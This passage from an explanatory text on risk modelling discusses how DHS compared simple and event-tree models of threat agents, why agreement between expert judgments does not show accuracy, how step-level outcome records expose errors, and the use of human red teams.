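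DHS also had a simpler model, which scored the agents on several criteria without the event tree. DHS says that it confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the tree's priorities. Someone who needed only a rough order could have used the simpler model and avoided thousands of questions. The remaining 20 to 25 percent deserved the most attention, since the modelers could ask which stage of the tree caused each difference and whether any evidence supported it. DHS made the same kind of comparison for releases inside large buildings. Treating the building as one space was a reasonable first approximation, but a model with three spaces showed more clearly who would be exposed.

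### Agreement is not accuracy

All these checks compare judgments with other judgments, so they can show that a model is consistent but not that it is true. DHS's two models came from the same program. If both relied on analysts who overrated one agent, both would have ranked it too high, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm the ranking. A direct estimate is a check only if the modeler collects it before anyone calculates the product.

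Records of outcomes can show whether a model is right, and a finer model needs fewer of them to reveal some errors. In the attack where responders and testers meant different things by "in", the model gives each attempt a 6 percent chance of success, but the true figure is 3 percent. After 400 attempts, 12 have succeeded instead of the predicted 24, a shortfall that would occur less than 1 percent of the time if the model were right. The error is in one step, taking control, where the model's probability is 60 percent and the true one is 30 percent. Records of that step reveal the error after only about 40 attempts, which produce 20 break-ins. Six of those 20 gangs take control instead of the predicted 12, which is about as unlikely as the shortfall after 400 attempts.

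The records must show how far each attempt got, and many don't. Testing one step also provides no information about the other steps or about routes that the model omits. The modeler should write down both the coarse and the fine model's predictions in advance, then use the same records to check which was closer.

For a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody can collect such records for the whole pathway. The National Research Council recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers, to test the scenarios that DHS's model ranked highest. Red teams can show what a list of steps leaves out, but not how often real attackers would try. Their members may also be more skilled or less determined than real attackers. If six of ten teams reach their goal by a route that the model lacks, the modeler should add the route before asking the experts for any more numbers.
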